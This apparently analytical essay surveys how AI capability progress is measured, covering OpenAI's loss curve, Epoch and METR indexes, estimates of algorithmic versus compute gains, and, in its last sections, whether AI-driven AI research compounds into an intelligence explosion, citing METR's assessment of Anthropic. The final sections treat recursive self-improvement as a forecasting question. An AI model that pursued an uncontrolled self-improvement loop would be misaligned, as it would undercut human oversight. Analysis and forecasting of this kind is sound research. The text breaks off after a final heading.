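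The test set's small size is a lesser concern because every model is tested on the same code, so a file that is unusually hard to predict is hard for all of them. The larger concern is that the test set contains only OpenAI's code. A developer can lower loss on code by training on more code, without making the model better at predicting anything else. Raschka lists the share of code in the training mixture among the dull details that produce pretraining gains. The code in the training data may also have become more similar to the test code over time, which would lower the loss further.

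Anthropic's loss curve offers a partial check on OpenAI's. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published it on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in reply to Pachocki's proposal that companies base shared limits on loss. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so their loss levels aren't comparable. But a fault in OpenAI's tokenizer or test set would not make Anthropic's loss fall faster, so the acceleration is probably at least partly real.

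If it is real, one possible explanation is more compute. The companies had much larger clusters of chips in 2026 than in 2023, and GPT-4.5 had already shown that a larger training run lowered OpenAI's loss. Another possible explanation is accumulated research. While OpenAI's products improved mainly through post-training, its researchers could keep finding better data and training methods in small experiments. The first new pretrained model to combine all these findings would then show two or three years of progress at once. A third possible explanation is that AI helped with the research.

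The difference between the two companies supports stored-up research as part of the explanation. A company that regularly pretrains new models has less of a backlog to release, and Anthropic's curve shows a smaller change of pace. The arithmetic is compatible with this but does not settle it. If the fall from 0.91 to about 0.76 is spread evenly between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2026, it comes to about 0.04 a year, which is nearly twice the rate before the break but only about a quarter of the rate after it. If stored-up research is the main cause, the steep fall should ease once OpenAI has used up the backlog. More compute or AI help could keep it going for longer, so the loss of the models released in 2027 will help to distinguish between these explanations.

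The curve doesn't show how much effective compute the improvement took, partly because nobody knows the irreducible floor for this code. Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of the measure. The corrected Chinchilla formula illustrates how much the floor matters, although researchers fitted it to different text and older methods. In that formula, reducible loss, which is the loss above the floor, falls as compute to the power −0.178, so the same drop in loss takes more compute closer to the floor. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.50, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would cut reducible loss from 0.41 to 0.26, which takes about 13 times the effective compute. If the floor were 0.65, the same fall would cut reducible loss from 0.26 to 0.11, which takes about 125 times.

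### Models with the same loss and different abilities

OpenAI's models improved greatly in 2024 and 2025, while their loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and o3 scored 149.

By the index's formula, a model at GPT-4o's level would score about 2% on the steeper of the two earlier example benchmarks, and a model at o3's level about 68%. A model at 150 would score 72%. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan agrees that large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability a great deal, as measured by ECI among other things, and hardly changed loss. The small change in loss is to be expected, because loss leaves out post-training.

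Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how fast ECI rises among open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, when their underlying pretrained models have the same loss. It rises 52% as fast as the best open-weight score does overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture of training data. About half of the progress in this group of models would therefore have happened with no improvement in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure holds for the leading companies' closed models, and for OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 it was clearly higher.

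A Google DeepMind preprint from January 2026, cited by KIberblick, also showed that the model with lower perplexity, and so lower loss, is not automatically the better one. Loss predicts a model's strength more reliably for a single developer, who can hold the data and the training recipe steady. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool and uses it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

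### The acceleration of 2024

Capability progress sped up across the industry in 2024 and 2025. If pretraining had been the only source of progress, it should have stalled at OpenAI in those years. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the two years before, with the change estimated to have come in April 2024. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration of 40%, in October 2024.

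Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether such breaks hold up. The researchers used four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. They fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line, the slowest-growing, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Because a flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a line, they judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. They fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked its predictions for the following six months, and repeated this with later dates.

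Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts on every measure except WeirdML, where a single straight line did best. The reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on any single measure, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

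WeirdML differs from the other tests in ways that may explain this. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of work. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The other measures mainly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

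Reasoning models also arrived alongside heavier reinforcement learning and larger inference compute budgets, and the study cannot separate these causes. The estimated date of the break, April 2024, is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. With so few record-setting models, the estimate could easily be off by that much.

The industry-wide curve may also give a false impression of steady acceleration. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist splits the ECI record by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and its models pulled ahead of the others. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. Because Anthropic's models had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI's before either change, they then caught up and took the lead. Each company's rate has therefore doubled only once.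 nostalgebraist suspects that both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that help with its research. If nostalgebraist is right, each speed-up came from starting to scale a new stage of training, which a company can do only once per stage.

### No matching break in 2026

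Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on ECI, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026. The previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was five points lower, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 a year earlier. That is a gain of 20 points in a year, compared with the rate of about 14 a year that Epoch AI had measured since September 2024. Even if the faster pace continued, it would be 1.4 times the old one, far less than the sevenfold change in OpenAI's loss.

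METR finds no break in early 2026 in ECI or in its own similar index, the METR Capability Index. If a loss curve reflects intelligence, it should leave some trace in tests of ability, and a research note METR published on 5 December offers a possible reason why it has not. As Techkoll summarises it, models differ in how well they use additional output tokens as well as in how well they predict text. A model that makes good use of a long chain of thought can gain on benchmarks while its loss stays the same, and models can write at length in the tests for both indexes. METR thinks OpenAI's models have relied on each ability to different degrees over time. It presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

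The idea explains 2024 and 2025 well, when scores improved and loss did not, but it has more trouble with 2026. If better pretraining began to add more to the scores and the total kept rising at about the same pace, then gains from longer reasoning must have slowed at about the same time. Pretraining and reasoning compete for the same chips and researchers, so a company that returned to pretraining might well have made slower progress on reasoning. Without such a link, the timing would be a strange coincidence. The break could also be hard to see because it occurred mainly at one company, and a different company may hold the best ECI score at any given time.

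Evaluators could test METR's hypothesis by giving every model the same small allowance of output tokens, so that differences in the use of long reasoning would matter much less. If the hypothesis is right, OpenAI's scores should then follow its models' loss more closely and start to climb faster in early 2026.

### Time horizons in tests and at work

Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. METR had earlier found a doubling time of seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

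METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how METR's task timings affect both. METR averages the times of the people who completed a task and treats the result as exact, even if only a few people tried. It ignores failed attempts, and it uses an estimate where nobody succeeded. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR's timings were off by as much as professionals typically differ from one another, the horizons would be 2.3 times too high or too low. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, because an error that affects every model alike shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

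If METR gave its longest tasks to its most skilled professionals, their times would understate how long those tasks take an ordinary professional, and horizons would appear to grow more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more of METR's data.

Figures that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI imply far shorter time horizons on real work than benchmarks do, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). Naam converts the ECI score of the best model available on 1 September 2026 into a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

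Part of the gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matches each company's figure with a benchmark estimate for the same model, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, which are still very large. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks need tasks that a computer can grade as right or wrong, which favours tidy problems over the messy ones in everyday work. Results from SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that KIberblick describes, are consistent with this. In the benchmark's simulated company, the best coding agents passed nearly two-thirds of the individual tests but fully completed only 8 of 101 tasks.

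Critics have replied that ECI may be the wrong starting point for this comparison, and that Anthropic, which has released less data of this kind, may be far ahead of the other two companies. They also object that some tasks are impossible, which is a strong objection at an 80% threshold. Suppose 15% of the requests in an office are impossible as stated, because a file is missing or the instructions contradict each other. To succeed on 80% of all requests, a model then has to succeed on 94% of the feasible ones. Since success rates fall as tasks get longer, it may reach 94% only on tasks of a few minutes, even if it regularly completes tasks that take hours. METR's tasks have less of this problem, so some of the gap is due to the requests rather than the models.

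A constant gap would not affect the growth rate. If real horizons were always a fortieth of benchmark horizons, they would double just as often and, at the current pace, reach each length about 19 months later. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, based on OpenAI's internal horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than it would have on the benchmark trend. That is four months of data from one company, whose staff may also have given the models harder work as the models improved. The data are a good reason to distrust any forecast about office work taken directly from METR's chart, but they are not yet enough to establish a slower trend.

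### The missing measurements of compute

All of these curves have dates on the horizontal axis, so they don't directly show returns to scale, which are the gains from a given increase in compute. Companies have mostly stopped publishing how much compute they use to train frontier models. Raschka would still like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP instead of dates. Outsiders can estimate FLOP from reports about chips and the length of training runs, as Epoch AI did for GPT-5, but these estimates are very uncertain, and OpenAI has not said how it divides the total between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

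GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have about the same loss, but without the missing compute figures we can't tell how much pretraining improved between them. If OpenAI used the same amount of pretraining compute for both, more than a year of pretraining research brought no gain on this measure. If it used a tenth as much for GPT-5.5, better methods and data made pretraining ten times as efficient.

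## How much progress comes from compute and how much from better methods

It is uncertain how much methods have improved, both at OpenAI and across the industry. Several groups have tried to resolve this by dividing the growth of effective compute into a part from more chips and a part from better methods and data.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose a laboratory trains its next model with four times the compute, and its improved methods need a third as much compute to reach any given performance. Since 4 × 3 = 12, the model should do as well as one trained with the old methods and 12 times the compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, 12 times the effective compute removes about 36% of the reducible loss.

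Because the two gains multiply, logarithms give each one's share of the total growth. In this example, the fourfold gain from compute accounts for 56% of the growth (log 4 / log 12), and the threefold gain from better methods accounts for the other 44%.

A laboratory can count its chips but cannot measure efficiency directly, so researchers usually estimate efficiency as the rise in capability that extra compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that labour and capital do not account for. The efficiency estimate includes the effects of new architectures and cleaner data, but also any error in the estimate of compute.

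### Estimates from past models

Forecasters have relied most on the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho and colleagues collected over 200 test results on two standard collections of text, for models from 2012 to 2023, and fitted scaling laws that let methods improve over time. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain from better methods over the whole period at about 22,000-fold and the growth in compute at about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 62% of the combined gain.

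Anson Ho, the first author, is now one of the estimate's sharper critics. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he concedes that his model assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower for this reason. With updated data, the confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

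Studies of newer models mostly give higher figures. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and selected those that reached some level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. A line fitted to these models gives a gain of 16- to 60-fold a year. This is the yearly reduction in the compute needed to match capabilities that others may already have reached. Developers who are catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and the large model's compute isn't counted. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. A reader who commented on Scher's analysis thought the result was too high, but agreed that threefold a year is too low.

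A trend line fitted to so few points can also be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and roughly matched it with around a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed to reach the same performance would fall more than 200-million-fold.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) credit compute far more than better methods. They used a regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to divide differences in MMLU-Pro scores among training compute, progress shared by all developers, advantages particular to one developer, and an unexplained remainder. Shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first and last parts of that period, or about 3.5-fold a year. But the compute used to train the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold, so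 they attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to scale.

That share depends heavily on which models they compared. Their best model from the early period is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Their best late model is GPT-4.5, which was exceptionally large. The comparison therefore starts below the frontier and ends at one of its most expensive models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, compute would have grown about 13-fold over the same interval, and its share would be a little over half if efficiency improved 7.5-fold.

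The same data show how much efficiency matters for smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a low score fell 50-fold. Mertens and colleagues also found that Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's used it only 2.3 times as efficiently. These figures don't rank the developers by talent, because Microsoft's Phi models learned from synthetic text, meaning text that other models wrote, and the figures again leave out the compute behind those other models.

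The table shows what each estimate implies if frontier compute grows fivefold a year. Epoch AI's figure is Ho's best guess, which includes post-training and has an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

| Estimate | Evidence | Efficiency gain a year | Efficiency's share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 39% |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, shared progress only, 2022–2025 | about 3.5× | 44% |
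| Epoch AI | Judgement based on several studies | 10× | 59% |
| Scher | Cheapest models to reach a given level, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 63–72% |

Ho's interval alone allows a share from 30 to 71%. Lifland's estimate in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* is 55%, near the middle of that range. The disagreement matters for forecasts of what happens when AI does AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds that the rate of efficiency progress is the largest single uncertainty in his forecast.

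### Methods that pay off only at scale

All these percentages assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, which isn't true of many methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. Mixture of experts is a design in which only some parts of the network process each token.

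A laboratory that goes from 10^20 to 10^25 FLOP and also adopts the new design can make these changes in either order. If it changes the design first, the design appears to give a 1.1-fold gain, and the rest appears to come from compute. If it adds the compute first, the design appears to give a fourfold gain. The final model is the same either way, so there is no single answer to how much of the progress came from compute and how much from the design.

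The effect follows from the shape of scaling curves. Suppose reducible loss falls as C^−a with the old method and as C^−b with the new one, where C is compute. If the new method needs C/f operations to match the old method at C, then f, the efficiency gain, grows as

f ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

When the exponents are equal, f is constant, so the method gives the same gain at every scale. If a is 0.08 and b is 0.10, f grows as C^0.2, so 100,000 times the compute makes the gain ten times larger without any further improvement in methods.

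Gundlach and colleagues tested how often this happens by training small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and removing improvements such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order. Most of these improvements had each saved less than half the compute. Their gains also overlapped, so multiplying the individual gains, including the one from switching from older architectures, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, while all the changes together gave 7.9-fold.

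The main exception was the transformer. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. In the team's experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss became more demanding. Extrapolating to the compute developers were using in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the change of architecture. Switching from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's, which also matters more in larger runs, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else together a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the changes in architecture and model-size advice account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

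On this account, much of the steady improvement that Ho and colleagues measured came from using two old ideas at ever larger scale. The measured rate of improvement therefore depends on the baseline. When increasingly large mixture-of-experts models are compared with LSTMs of equal compute, efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same models have a constant twofold advantage.

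The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP and the estimate for 2023 is for about five orders of magnitude more compute. Gundlach and colleagues find that the two changes still account for most of the total when the difference between the curves is 25% larger or smaller, but they cannot rule out that the curves bend. They also treat mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, which may err in the other direction. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute, to an estimated sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other.

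Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues that DeepSeek's most useful innovations worked best in large runs. A reply points out that researchers first developed all three of the largest advances the paper identifies at tiny scale. Both claims can be true, because small experiments can turn up a promising method but may make it look barely worth adopting.

Davidson thinks the problem is much smaller for companies that measure their progress every few months. In another of his invented examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, a 3.3-fold gain. If the company runs its 2026 methods on the 2025 budget, the result matches what the 2025 methods would achieve with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain. The difference between the two gains is the part that depended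 on having more compute. Davidson wants companies to publish such figures, which would help settle the question more than another regression on public data.

### Better data or better models

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that a large fraction of what is called "algorithmic progress" is really improvement in training data, though he bases this on experience and gives no detailed evidence.

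Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment to separate the effects of model recipes and training data. They took published recipes from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and public collections of training text from the same years. The earliest collection held about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The latest drew on far more of the web, and its pages were chosen with a classifier trained to pick ones likely to improve a model. The researchers then trained old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data, with up to 10^19 FLOP. They couldn't compare losses fairly across different training data, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

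Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years. Data accounts for two-thirds of that on a log scale. The combined gain is about 1.9-fold a year, well below Ho and colleagues' estimate. The study begins after the switch to transformers, and its models are too small to benefit much from methods that help most at large scale.

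Data's two-thirds share may not hold for frontier models, whose largest runs use some ten million times as much compute. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity and benefit from carefully chosen text, while large ones can learn from almost any text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same pages many times, which works less well. Much research on models is aimed at keeping very large runs from failing. This work appears to be worth little at 10^19 FLOP, but frontier runs might not be possible without it. Both effects would reduce data's share at the frontier.

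The results also depend on the choice of tests, because a collection rich in educational pages will help a model answer quiz questions more than it helps with other work. Whether to credit the gain to data or to methods is partly a matter of definition, since somebody had to design the classifier that selected the pages.

### Byrnes's argument and the replies

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that people use "algorithmic progress" to mean several unrelated things. He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have brought perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He puts better data, methods for handling longer documents, new kinds of training such as reinforcement learning, and engineering that gets more out of particular chips in separate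 categories. Gains from chip-specific engineering have a ceiling because a chip cannot be more than fully used.

Byrnes mainly disputes Amodei's 2025 guess that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which he suspects involves double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, buys more chips, and finds that the larger cluster reaches only 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%. If the company records a 1.5-fold gain in methods and also counts all the new chips, it has counted the same improvement twice.

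As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small open project that matched GPT-2's performance for $73. OpenAI's original training run seven years earlier cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. He suggests that the reduction could be sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and eightfold from data. Those factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses that show his account is possible, and other combinations would fit equally well.

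Commenters on the post raised several objections:

- One listed 15 techniques in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, and credited one of them, the Muon optimizer, with a twofold gain. Gundlach replied that his team had deliberately stopped in the first half of 2023. Byrnes raised his own estimate in response to such comments.
- Another argued that reinforcement learning belongs in the efficiency figures, because a small model that has had it can match a much larger one that has not.
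- A third doubted that experiments as small as Gundlach's could detect the benefits in question.

The objection about reinforcement learning is the strongest one against the claim that methods contribute little, but Byrnes doesn't make that claim. He agrees that reinforcement learning has been important and only denies that it explains the exponential trends people quote. Ho's essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of ten times the pretraining compute on some science and mathematics tests, although each answer costs more. That gain has to count in any account of what drives capability, but Byrnes is probably right that researchers have been slower to find better ways for a network to learn from text than the headline figures suggest.

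A dispute in the same thread shows how hard it is to tell afterward what caused an improvement. DeepMind's Gopher models, from 2021, used about a tenth as much compute as two open model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a common-sense test. A commenter took this as evidence of unpublished methods. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had trained Gopher on about 20 times as much text from books, and nobody outside DeepMind could tell who was right.

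### How much of this is understanding

None of these figures separates understanding from trial and error. The clearest gain from understanding is the Chinchilla correction, which accounts for about 16% of the total gain on a log scale in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. The transformer accounts for 72%. Its designers had reasons for their choices, but researchers discovered its steeper scaling curve by measurement.

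The NanoGPT speedrun allows a closer look because its participants publish every successful step. They compete to train a 124-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. The starting recipe was much like GPT-2's, so many early records came from catching up with published research. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the gain is about 1.6-fold a year.

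An analyst went through all 77 records with an AI coding tool and sorted them by where the main idea came from. Ideas taken directly from a paper or software library produced a 6.7-fold speedup, ideas adapted from earlier work threefold, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these are 55%, 32% and 14% of the total speedup. The analyst also rated how deep each idea was. Shallow and moderate changes, such as updating a standard software library or lowering a single setting from 30 to 15, produced about a 21-fold speedup. Deep ideas and breakthroughs produced the remaining 1.5-fold or so, which is 11% of the total on the same scale.

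One of the breakthroughs was Muon, which changes how training turns errors into adjustments to the weights. Developers later used it in the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, so the competition can produce ideas that matter elsewhere. Muon has a mathematical rationale, but it entered the record because it made training faster, which doesn't require an explanation of why it works. Contributors also borrowed techniques that someone else may already have understood well, so the 11% is not a strict upper limit on what understanding contributed. The records also leave out failed attempts, so they don't show how often a good explanation failed to produce an improvement.

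Still, developers mostly try things and keep what works. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this to their ability to train directly for the scores they use to judge progress, which lets performance improve without a mature theory.

AI systems can now do this kind of work too. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), the company Prime Intellect described how two coding agents used about 10,000 runs to set new records in a version of the contest that counts training steps. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company then gave 18 models the same task without internet access. The best, Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record.

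None of the 153 attempts produced a fundamentally new method, and nearly all the models found similar ideas. The stronger models were better experimenters. They repeated borderline tests, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, and removed changes that had stopped helping. Some also built small simulations of how a mechanism worked. Prime Intellect reports that this often improved their understanding, but it did not always make training faster. For example, Kimi K3 used a simulation to design a theoretically cleaner version of Muon's update, which did worse in training.

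## Whether returns compound when AI does AI research

Prime Intellect's agents improved a training recipe by running experiments, much as human engineers do. When an AI company uses its models this way, better models help it find better methods, which it uses to train better models. This research feedback loop could speed up capability gains without more chips or a better understanding of neural networks. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers expect the loop to lead to a rapid acceleration, while others regard AI as one more software tool for researchers.

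Returns compound when a gain in capability raises the rate of the next gain. If the best models gain 14 ECI points a year and AI tools permanently double that pace, the models gain 28 points every year from then on, but returns haven't compounded because the pace stays constant. Returns would compound if each gain of 14 points made the next one arrive in 20% less time. Successive gains would then take 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on. The total time is always less than five years, however many gains are added, so on paper capability passes every level within five years. Something would stop it in practice, but this is what people mean by an intelligence explosion. Researchers also find the easy improvements first, which works against compounding because each new improvement takes more work.

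### The loop and its threshold

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages:

1. A higher ECI score gives a company more research labour, because its AI can do more of the work and do it better.
2. More labour produces more total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
3. More research effort produces a higher ECI score.

The question is whether AI research done by AI would speed up if the company got no more compute. If each round of improvement required more chips, progress could accelerate only as fast as companies could buy them.

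Many models of an intelligence explosion reduce the answer to one number, r. Davidson gives the usual way to estimate it:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

In other words, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, and the number of AI researchers those chips can run grows in proportion to efficiency. One doubling of total research multiplies the workforce by 2^r. The next doubling requires twice as much work, so compared with the previous one it takes

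2 / 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

times as long. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 1.5, each takes 71% as long as the one before and progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, each takes 41% longer, and progress continues but slows down. The threshold is therefore r = 1, provided that research needs nothing except labour. Experiments also need compute, which makes the condition harder to meet.

### How much research labour AI supplies

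OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time for one coding agent. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference compute a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

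The figure of 3.1 measures agents' time rather than their results, so eight hours an agent spends on a hopeless idea count in full. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once more than half the time. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI says people still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

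Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its model research AI leads. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright (2026) sorted this research into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. They estimate that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. As Tadepalli notes, the company published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't check how it rated any particular task.

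Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that the increase still implies that a researcher's effective output has at least doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagree.

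All these numbers indicate a large rise in research labour within a year, so the first stage of the loop is working. None of them measures the effect on capability.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the whole loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

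Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, about the same as the recent rise in the pace of the best public ECI scores. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

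Including unreleased models affects the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, with the arrival of Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged trend. That interpretation is much harder to defend once Anthropic's internal models are included.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold if the current pace is 1.9 times the old one, or about 1.3-fold if it is 1.4 times the old one. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year, so only the lower estimate is close to his forecast.

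Nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025 because the company began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, but thinks AI has since become the main cause. Most of its reasons are secret because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, to avoid helping other developers. METR took no payment and saw far more than any other outsider, so its judgement deserves some weight. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. The benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many of them.

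METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration.

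A doubled pace does not yet show compounding, which would require the pace to rise again as the models improve. METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent this over the following 12 months, though researchers told it that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson is more cautious, considering the same report evidence for accelerating progress but thinking "it could still go either way". He adds that full automation would make research much faster even if the loop never passed the threshold.

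### Whether labour can replace experiments

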